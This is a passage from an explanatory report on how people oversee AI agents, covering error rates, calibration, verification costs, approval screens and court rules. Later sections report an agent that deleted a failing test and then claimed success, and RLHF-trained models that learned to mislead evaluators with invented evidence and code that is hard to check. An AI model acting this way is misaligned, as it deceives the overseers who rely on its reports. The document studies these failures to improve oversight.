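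Knowing the agent's error rate would help the Brooklyn lawyer decide how long to spend checking its answers. By the earlier calculation, if a question would take her five hours to answer herself, checking the agent's answer saves time only if it takes less than 5p hours, where p is the probability that the agent is right. If she knows only that p is between 0.5 and 0.95, the limit could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.75 hours.

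### Averages and single cases

An average error rate describes a tool on a kind of task, such as "this agent is wrong on 20% of limitation questions". A confidence statement describes one output, such as "I am 90% sure that this claim is in time". Confidence statements are calibrated if they come true as often as they should, so that for every level of confidence c:

P(answer is right, given stated confidence c) = c

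Suppose three agents each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 answers, 70% on the other 50 | 45 and 35 |
| B | 80% on all 100 | 80 |
| C | 99% on 50 answers, 90% on the other 50 | 45 and 35 |

Agents A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B states its average accuracy for every answer. If a lawyer has time to check half the answers, A's less confident half contains 15 of the 20 errors, while a random half of B's contains about ten. Agent C overstates its accuracy by nine points on one half and 20 on the other, or 14.5 on average. Its less confident half still contains 15 errors, so its stated confidence is as useful as A's for choosing what to check first. But using it to decide what to leave unchecked is dangerous, because one in ten of the answers C marks as 99% certain is wrong.

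### What the rules ask of New York lawyers

The American Bar Association advised its members on generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). As Williams quotes it, lawyers should reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and how thoroughly they should check its output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may verify less if earlier testing of the tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

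New York's courts adopted their own rule, Part 161, effective June 1, 2026. The rule, published in the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), permits lawyers and parties to use AI to prepare court papers and sets a policy that they should not have to disclose it. The duty to review is in an appendix, as a model rule that individual courts may adopt. In courts that have adopted it, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The signature certifies that the review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if it did not. A notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) describes this review as a requirement of the new rule, which is accurate only for courts that have adopted the model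 rule.

The model rule would not have protected the Brooklyn client. The three decisions the agent cited are real, so a brief citing them would contain nothing fabricated. The rule also covers only papers that go to a court or another party, and the lawyer used the agent's answer to advise her client privately. Her ordinary duty of competence still applies, but it doesn't help her identify which answers to doubt.

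A lawyer must look up every citation whether an AI tool invents one in ten or one in 10,000, so she can comply with the ban on fabrications without knowing the tool's error rate. She needs the rate to understand the tool's limits and to verify in proportion to the task. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, found that the state's rules, ethics opinions, bar reports and training materials repeatedly call for such figures without supplying any. Legal educators tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate". In one report, a bar association tells legal aid organisations to include error rates in their measures of success, and the state bar concedes that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. The court system approves tools for its own staff, but approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular legal task.

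According to Williams, institutions fill the gap with written policies, private pilots, human review, specialists, local testing and training. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi, a law firm's written policy required its lawyers to check AI output independently, but one of them still filed invented material. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses. Training may not be much of a safeguard either, since the physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of it.

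Testing an agent privately gives a lawyer some evidence of its error rate, but usually very little. If she tries ten questions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate would get all ten right about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To bring the upper limit down to 1%, she would need about 300 questions without an error. The result also goes out of date quickly. An article in the National Law Review calls Opinion 512 inconsistent because it lets prior experience justify less checking while describing these tools as "a rapidly moving target".

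Williams finds one exception, technology-assisted review, which courts have accepted for over a decade based on measured error rates. Measurement is easier there because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. He argues that a generated draft has none of these advantages, and that its uniqueness rules out the usual statistical estimates. The last point goes too far, because every patient is unique too, and researchers still estimate how often a diagnostic tool is wrong by testing it on a sample of patients. Williams's own proposal for error rates by task depends on the same kind of sampling. The harder problem is that each test question needs an agreed right answer, and lawyers may have to do the whole task by hand, or argue about it, to reach one.

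### Physicians who could have learned the error rate

Professionals might also learn a tool's error rate by using it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 people who reported working as doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups.

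| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment decisions made the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 48% of the others, because fewer of the others got the drug. To detect this, a physician had to compare treated patients under one label with treated patients under the other. In the second experiment, about 70% of patients recovered under either label, so recovery rates did not make the labels look right. The average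 physician also left about 25 patients untreated and could have noticed that they did just as well as the treated ones. The ratings of 67.6 and 69.5 may be high partly because physicians misread the question, since both are close to the share of treated patients who recovered. A misreading would not explain why physicians rated the drug differently for the two labels.

Only the physicians in the study's first experiment rated the AI's reliability, and they did so once, after the last patient. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5. The study therefore does not show that 223 physicians kept rating the AI as reliable after the results contradicted it, although it is sometimes described that way. Physicians who gave lower ratings were not measurably less influenced by the labels when they decided whom to treat.

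The task was artificial, and Vinas and colleagues note that participants probably assumed someone had already validated the AI. In practice, doctors would know more about each patient, but they would rarely get 60 immediate and unambiguous results. A lawyer may wait a year to find out whether a claim was filed in time. If people learn this slowly even from immediate, clear feedback, personal experience with a tool is a weak basis for checking it less, and a published error rate would be more useful.

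### An average cannot pick out the error

The main objection to relying on error rates is that a reviewer has to accept or reject each output individually, and an average error rate doesn't help distinguish the wrong ones from the right ones. A reviewer who learns that an agent is right 80% of the time has a good reason to accept more of its answers, but no reason to accept one rather than another.

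Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this on 272 members of the US public. Participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, and received a bonus for correct judgements. One group worked alone. The others saw predictions from an AI that was right about 32 of the 40 people. Some of these groups saw only the predictions, while others were also shown either the AI's overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy on similar people together with its overall accuracy. The researchers chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight errors came with low confidence and low accuracy on similar people, and the other four with misleadingly high scores on both.

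The published regression results compare the odds that people followed the AI with the odds for people who saw only its prediction. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong, signal low | AI wrong, signal high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Confidence in this prediction | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

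The overall figure raised people's odds of following the AI by about a third, whether the AI was right or wrong. The increases for wrong predictions could be due to chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if an average makes people more willing to accept predictions but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The two case-level signals led people to follow more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones that carried a warning. They also made people more likely to accept errors that came with a high signal.

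The gain in correct judgements was small. People working alone got 78.0% right, those told the AI's average accuracy got 79.6%, those who saw its confidence scores got 82.5%, and those who saw its accuracy on similar people got 81.5%. Someone who copied the AI every time would have got 80% right. The gain would presumably have been larger if the signals had flagged more than half of the errors.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article on physicians' reliance by an overlapping group of researchers, appears to draw on the same experiment. It recommends showing physicians the AI's accuracy on similar cases, and says this is especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. But in those cases, people who saw the accuracy on similar people accepted more errors than people who saw only the prediction. They accepted somewhat fewer than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference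 was not significant. It is also unclear whether physicians would respond as the public did.

Qazi and colleagues tested both kinds of information together in their second trial, from June 2026, which involved 72 physicians and six written cases. Three of the cases had planted errors in the AI's recommendation. The nudge combined the tool's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The income experiment suggests that the colours should help physicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones more than the baseline accuracy does, but only if the planted errors get a warning colour.

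### How people use a confidence score

An earlier experiment shows why a good confidence score may fail to improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Each worker made a prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, a figure the researchers had checked against the AI's actual accuracy.

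Workers who saw the AI's confidence score chose its answer more often when the score was above 80%, and sometimes less often when it was below 60%. Without the score, workers relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. Workers used the score sensibly, but it didn't make their final answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues point out that the workers and the AI found the same cases hard. Workers mostly agreed with the AI already when it was confident, and their own guesses were no better than its answers when it wasn't.

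The form of the question made improvement harder still. With two possible answers, the AI never chooses one it rates as less than 50% likely. Even at a calibrated confidence of 55%, its answer is more likely to be right than the alternative, unless the person has information the AI lacks. A reviewer can therefore use low scores to decide which answers to check, but not as grounds to reject them. Checking helps only if she can find out more, which a lawyer can do by running another search but an online worker looking at a table of census data cannot.

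Other results are better. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with help from an AI, and well-calibrated confidence scores raised the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. The scores may have helped more here because people who got a warning about a puzzle could solve it themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also showed nine other workers a chart of how much each fact about a person had contributed to the prediction, instead of a confidence score. Unlike the workers who saw the score, these workers did not rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right. With nine people in each group, the evidence is thin, but it suggests that a plain statement of reliability can be more useful than an account of the model's reasons.

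Most language models express confidence in prose, which people find harder to interpret than a number. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, but the answers were no more accurate. People judged the answers' accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, so an agent's wording affects how much people trust its answers even if its developer didn't intend it to.

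### Where a case-level signal can come from

The simplest source is the model's own stated confidence. Williams cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which general-purpose models estimated their own reliability poorly on legal questions. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the finding is weak evidence about an agent built on a current one. Calibration, like an error rate, has to be measured again for each model and kind of task. On long tasks, accurate confidence in each step can still leave a reader far too confident in the result. If an agent takes 20 steps and its stated confidence of 99% in each is accurate, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 82%, assuming that the errors are independent.

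Software can also run the same task again and compare the conclusions. Suppose an agent is right on 800 of 1,000 tasks, and a second run agrees with 90% of the right answers and repeats 40% of the wrong ones. The two runs then disagree on 200 tasks, and the first answer is wrong in 120 of them, or 60%. They agree on the other 800, and the first answer is wrong in 80 of those, or 10%. The reviewer then knows whether the 60% or the 10% error rate applies to each answer, instead of having only the 20% average. On the earlier calculation for the emergency cases, a 60% error rate would still not justify a physician in overruling the AI outright, but it would justify another test.

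The income AI in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues worked on a similar principle. It consisted of many decision trees, each trained slightly differently, and its confidence was the average of their probabilities. It could still be confidently wrong, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Repeated runs of one agent can also share a mistake. If the Brooklyn agent concludes every time that First Department law applies because the contractor is in Manhattan, ten runs will produce the same wrong deadline, and the lawyer will be reassured because they agree.

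Accuracy on similar past cases does not depend on whether the agent agrees with itself, but similar cases may be scarce. Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, proposes two estimates for each case, one based only on similar cases and one that also draws on prior expectations. In a simple version, if an AI was right on all three similar cases, the first estimate is 100%. Adding ten imaginary cases at its overall accuracy of 80% gives a second estimate of (3 + 8)/(3 + 10), or about 85%. A large gap between the two is a warning that the evidence from similar cases is thin. Cabitza applied the method to medical images, where similarity is easier to compute than it would be for a legal question that depends on one clause.

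A separate checking tool can also supply a signal. In a 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which Williams describes, AI systems looked for errors planted in legal briefs. The system that found the most caught 83% of them, but over half of its warnings were about correct citations. The systems reliably found cases that did not exist, but they were much worse at noticing when a real case did not support the claim, which is the error that takes a lawyer longest to check.

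## Overload, timing and the effort of checking

A reviewer is overloaded when the checks worth making take longer than the time she has. Each extra line of a log she reads then takes time and attention from other checks. This is a serious drawback of long action traces, since only about a quarter of an agent's steps bear on its answer.

### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making when

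p × d × h > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, h is the harm she avoids by finding it, and c is the effort the check takes. The rule doesn't account for correct answers she might wrongly discard.

Suppose an analyst's agent summarises press coverage for an internal meeting. The summary has a 20% chance of containing an error that matters, and the error would waste about $100 of her colleagues' time. A half-hour check would catch such an error half the time, saving $10 on average. If her time costs $100 an hour, the check costs $50, so she should skip it.

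Suppose a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour asks an agent for the filing deadline on a $200,000 claim, and there is a 5% chance that the date it gives is too late. These figures are invented to illustrate how much her choice of check matters.

| Check | Cost | Chance of finding the error | Average harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the decisions the agent quoted (1 hour) | $300 | 2% | $200 |
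| Read the search filters in the tool-call log (2 minutes) | $10 | 20% | $2,000 |
| Repeat the search herself (4 hours) | $1,200 | 80% | $8,000 |

Rereading the quoted decisions isn't worth an hour, even with this much at stake, because they would probably look fine. Repeating the search is worth four hours if the agent gets at least about one deadline in 130 wrong. If she has only half an hour to check ten such deadlines, she can still read all ten sets of filters.

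People seem to check an AI's work more when checking takes less effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) gave people mazes for which an AI predicted the right exit, and varied the size of the maze and the kind of explanation. Explanations can reduce over-reliance, they found, when they make the prediction easy enough to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), twelve regular users of generative AI said they checked less when a task was unimportant, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well.

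That is roughly what the rule recommends, but it only works if people have a fair idea of p and d.

### Programmers who missed hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested 36 Python users, most of whom rated themselves intermediate. Each worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

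Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it.

Participants who missed a defect had usually done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks. In 23, they checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, and this fixed at most one defect in total. In 40, they examined a particular risk and fixed 26 defects. One program, for example, ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a member's bill. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of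 the defect but did not recognise it.

d was close to zero for a general check and about 65% for a targeted one. Part of the difference probably comes from skill, since better programmers are more likely to know what to target. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the groups had only six and seven people.

Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

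A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The size of the drop is another reason for caution. Participants fixed about 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level.

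### How developers ration their attention

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed the 17 developers who reported relying on spot checks and rules of thumb. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. All 17 developers used coding agents at work, and 12 worked at Microsoft.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits on what it could do, wrote standing instructions, agreed a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. Afterwards they reviewed the result, more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would rely on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Corrections took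 a lot of work because the agent might change something else while fixing a problem, and the developer then had to review the code again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used in these reviews. Each saves time, but other evidence suggests where each can fail.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Reading the plan instead of the work | Agents often leave planned steps undone, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found |
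| Taking passed tests as proof that the code is right | All the hidden defects in the Python experiment passed the automatic checks |
| Skimming the output, the agent's reasons or its list of changes | A missing step leaves nothing to notice |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar material | The developer is least able to spot an error there |

Skipping the check of unfamiliar code is understandable, since checking is slow and likely to miss things, but that doesn't make the code any safer. One developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. This takes less effort than learning a new programming language, but both agents may make the same mistake.

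The interviews describe heavy users at well-funded companies, who gave agents fairly small tasks. Watching an agent work might be more worthwhile on a long task, where an early mistake can spoil hours of work. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists timely intervention as one of four components of effective oversight, along with understanding the system, seeing its actions and having control over them.

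*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent that operates a computer, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan, but participants did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Interviews suggested that being allowed to step in was not enough, and that people intervened when they could tell that a moment called for their judgement.

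### Approving one action at a time

Many agents pause before a consequential action and ask for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic see "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of this method. Users who get many requests start approving them without looking.

Even an attentive user may lack the information she needs to judge an agent's request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent copied raw invoice rows into the file.

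The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each of them one of four approval screens. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first screen briefly described the next action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do, such as send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows.

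| Screen | Safe requests approved (H) | Unsafe requests approved (F) | Approximate d′ | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Stated consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

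The volunteers who saw more evidence were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, but they took about twice as long and found the work harder. It is less certain whether stating the consequence improves on the log. After adjustment, volunteers who saw the consequence approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. They also decided about five seconds faster, so stating the consequence may well be worthwhile even if it prevents no extra errors.

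Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary use. If one request in 100 is unsafe, replacing the short description with the full log adds about 37 minutes of reading per 100 requests and prevents about 0.2 unsafe approvals. That is about two and three quarter hours of reading for each unsafe approval prevented, which would be worthwhile to stop a leak of confidential invoices but far too long to prevent a misplaced calendar entry. The actual reading time per prevented approval is probably higher, because people who almost never see an unsafe request are unlikely to stay as alert as these volunteers.

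### Who should judge first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming her own may stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such features can reduce over-reliance. These features take effort to use, though, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note early evidence that users like systems less when the design reduces over-reliance.

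Xu and colleagues' skin-disease experiments also tested the order of judgement. Half of the participants made a diagnosis, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. The other half saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its diagnosis first. It concludes that their ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

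The figures in the preprint don't fully support that conclusion. Xu and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, participants did worse if they saw its output first, but the order made no clear difference to final accuracy overall. For physicians, the estimated difference was two percentage points, with a confidence interval from −9.1 to 5.0. The largest increase in deference was 19 points, among physicians who saw a language model's explanation. But the 153 physicians were split among eight conditions, so 19 points is only three or four people. Deference was also measured in the same flawed way as in the comparison with medical students.

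In a trial with written cases, physicians did slightly better, if anything, when they saw the AI's assessment before making their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to assess cases either before or after seeing GPT-4's assessment. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

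These results may be compatible with the worry about anchoring. GPT-4 alone scored higher than physicians without AI, so staying close to its answer usually helped. The trial had no planted errors and did not measure how often physicians accepted wrong advice. After physicians who answered first saw the AI's view, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

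The trial also found that the AI anchored on physicians' answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to echo them despite an instruction to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them first, and in 3% when it had not. Because an echoed opinion adds little, Everett and colleagues did not really test two independent judgements. A test of that would require software that gives the AI the case alone and hides its answer until the physician has recorded hers.

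A lawyer who delegates a day of research would have to do that research herself to form her own view first. But before opening the report, she could take two minutes to write down what the answer should depend on, such as which court's rulings bind her judge. This would have given the Brooklyn lawyer a specific point to look for in the search log. No experiment described here tested a step this small, but it resembles the targeted checks that worked for the programmers.

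### Do agents push people out of the loop?

In a position paper from August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents produce more material than anyone can follow and ask for approval so often that people stop reading. They also warn of a possible feedback loop, in which developers train agents on tired users' approvals and so reward output that is easy to approve.

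The argument is strongest on attention, where the experiments on hidden defects and approval screens fit it well. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, and much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from people's own reports. The drop in unaided performance at the Polish colonoscopy centres is only weak evidence of such a loss. In the Python experiment, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden defects. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the developer interviews are not fully independent support for it, because Passi co-wrote both papers.

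The paper proposes remedies of six kinds but does not test them. Related studies provide some evidence for a few.

| Remedy | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Recording one's own answer first; verifying before a risky step | Forcing functions can reduce over-reliance; results on the order of judgement are mixed |
| Better-chosen decisions | Limits on what the agent may do alone; reviewing related actions together | Chen and colleagues found fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies |
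| Monitoring reviewers | Planted errors; alerts when review times fall | Planted errors measure how well people check, but that alone doesn't show that using them improves checking |
| Training | Regular practice without AI; lessons in critical evaluation | The trial of AI-trained physicians leaves the effect of training unclear |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shifts | The case rests on general knowledge of fatigue |
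| Roles | Expert reviewers who gain nothing from approving | The case rests on an argument about incentives |

The paper makes two further proposals, which it describes as new. They are to track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Python experiment partly supports the objection, since participants checked better after seeing their results. But they got those results within the session, and professionals rarely get feedback that quickly.

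Better explanations and logs can solve only part of the problem, according to the paper, because no interface can fix an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise. In the approval experiment, better evidence reduced unsafe approvals by more than half, but they still occurred in about one in four cases.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers make agents more reliable, but this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated. The checking rule suggests that people should check less as p falls, and they could reasonably stop checking press summaries. For the $200,000 deadline, repeating the search is still worth the time even when the agent is wrong only once in 100. If the lawyer's own research skills have meanwhile declined, d falls too. Under the rule, checking may then no longer be worth her time, even though each remaining error costs as much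 as ever.

Her employer could at least estimate d by planting errors. If a firm inserts an error into 20 draft reports and a reviewer catches 12, her d for that kind of error is about 60%, though with so few reports it could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The firm would have to remove every planted error before a report reached a client. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring of this kind is workplace surveillance, which managers could also use to judge performance. Reviewers who know about the test may also learn to look for the kind of error the firm plants and miss the agent's own errors.

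## Training agents to report on their work

Software can record every search an agent makes, but recognizing that one search filter decides a lawyer's case takes some understanding of the legal question. Developers can try to train the agent to have that understanding. It therefore makes sense for the surrounding software to keep the record and for the agent to point out what matters in it.

### A better report on the Brooklyn case

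Suppose the Brooklyn agent makes the same mistake as before but ends with a fuller report. The call numbers refer to the log, and the details are again invented.

| Part of the report | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The claim is probably in time. Six years apply and about two remain. Confidence 70%. | Three decisions, with the passages quoted |
| Requirements met | Found appellate decisions on defective building work, read the leading three, worked out the date | Calls 7 to 10 |
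| Requirements not met | Did not check whether the three decisions are still good law | No citator search in the log |
| Assumption | First Department decisions govern, because the contractor's office is in Manhattan | Call 7, court filter |
| Searches that found nothing | First Department decisions applying three years to a building contract | Call 11 |
| Departure from the plan | The plan was to search New York's appellate decisions, but the search covered one department of four | Plan, step 1; call 7 |
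| Irreversible actions | None | Permission field of every call |
| Strongest reason against | Negligence claims have only three years. If a court treats this as one, the claim expired a year ago. | The limitation statute |

The agent still hasn't found the Second Department decision and its answer is still wrong, but a lawyer who knows where she will file can now reject the assumption in a few seconds. The court filter appears under two headings so that if the agent fails to list it as an assumption, a lawyer can still find it by comparing the plan with the log.

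The software could fill in some of this table itself. It has access to the permission for each call, and it can attach the links to the log so that the agent can't cite a search it never ran. The entry on searches that found nothing could still mislead her, because that search also covered only one department.

Agents sometimes have the facts for such a report and leave them out. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that was converting a set of software tests and deleted one that kept failing. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning trace, but its closing message listed the tests as converted, with a green tick. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some of these sessions were also among those that Tang and colleagues searched for complaints. Zhang's rate is lower, presumably because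 the threshold was stricter.

### When approval is the reward

Developers shape much of an agent's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a number, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns to produce what the scorer rewards, which may not be what the developer wanted.

The obvious person to score a report is its reader, who may miss mistakes in it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions become the reward. A lawyer who approved the Brooklyn agent's original summary would be rewarding a mistake she hadn't noticed.

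Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per story question. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program.

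| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training (F) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. On the stories, they learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the tests people tended to try.

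Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task were not given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The model in training was given so little of each story that it could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

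They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Changing the model and the smaller details was enough to remove the original pattern, but accuracy then stayed near chance, so the full text seems to have let the model learn to be right. They don't dispute the general hazard and write that it has occurred in production systems trained on user feedback.

Together, the two papers suggest that the danger depends on what the scorer can check. If the scorer has the evidence, a correct answer may be the easiest way to get a high score. A professional's thumbs-up on a finished report is closer to the flawed setup, because she has often read only the report. So developers who want honest reports need to base scores on something other than her impression.

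### Scoring a stated probability

For confidence, such a score has existed for decades. Suppose the agent states a probability x that its answer is right. Once the truth is known, the penalty is the squared distance between x and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the agent's real estimate is p, its expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

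The last term doesn't depend on x. The term before it is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so the agent minimizes its expected penalty by stating its real estimate. If that estimate is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating either 90% or 50%.

Squaring the distance matters because, if the penalty were the plain distance, an agent with an estimate of 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators under a scheme with a similar flaw. An evaluator earned $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, $4 and $2 at 75% confidence, and $2 for saying she was unsure. Someone who was only guessing would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by saying she was unsure. Wen and colleagues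 acknowledge that the scheme discouraged people from reporting doubt, so the confidence their evaluators expressed in wrong outputs is hard to interpret.

The squared penalty is also lower when an agent states less confidence in its weaker answers. Of the three agents compared earlier, A has the lowest average penalty, at 0.150. B, which states the same confidence for every answer, averages 0.160, and the overconfident C averages 0.174.

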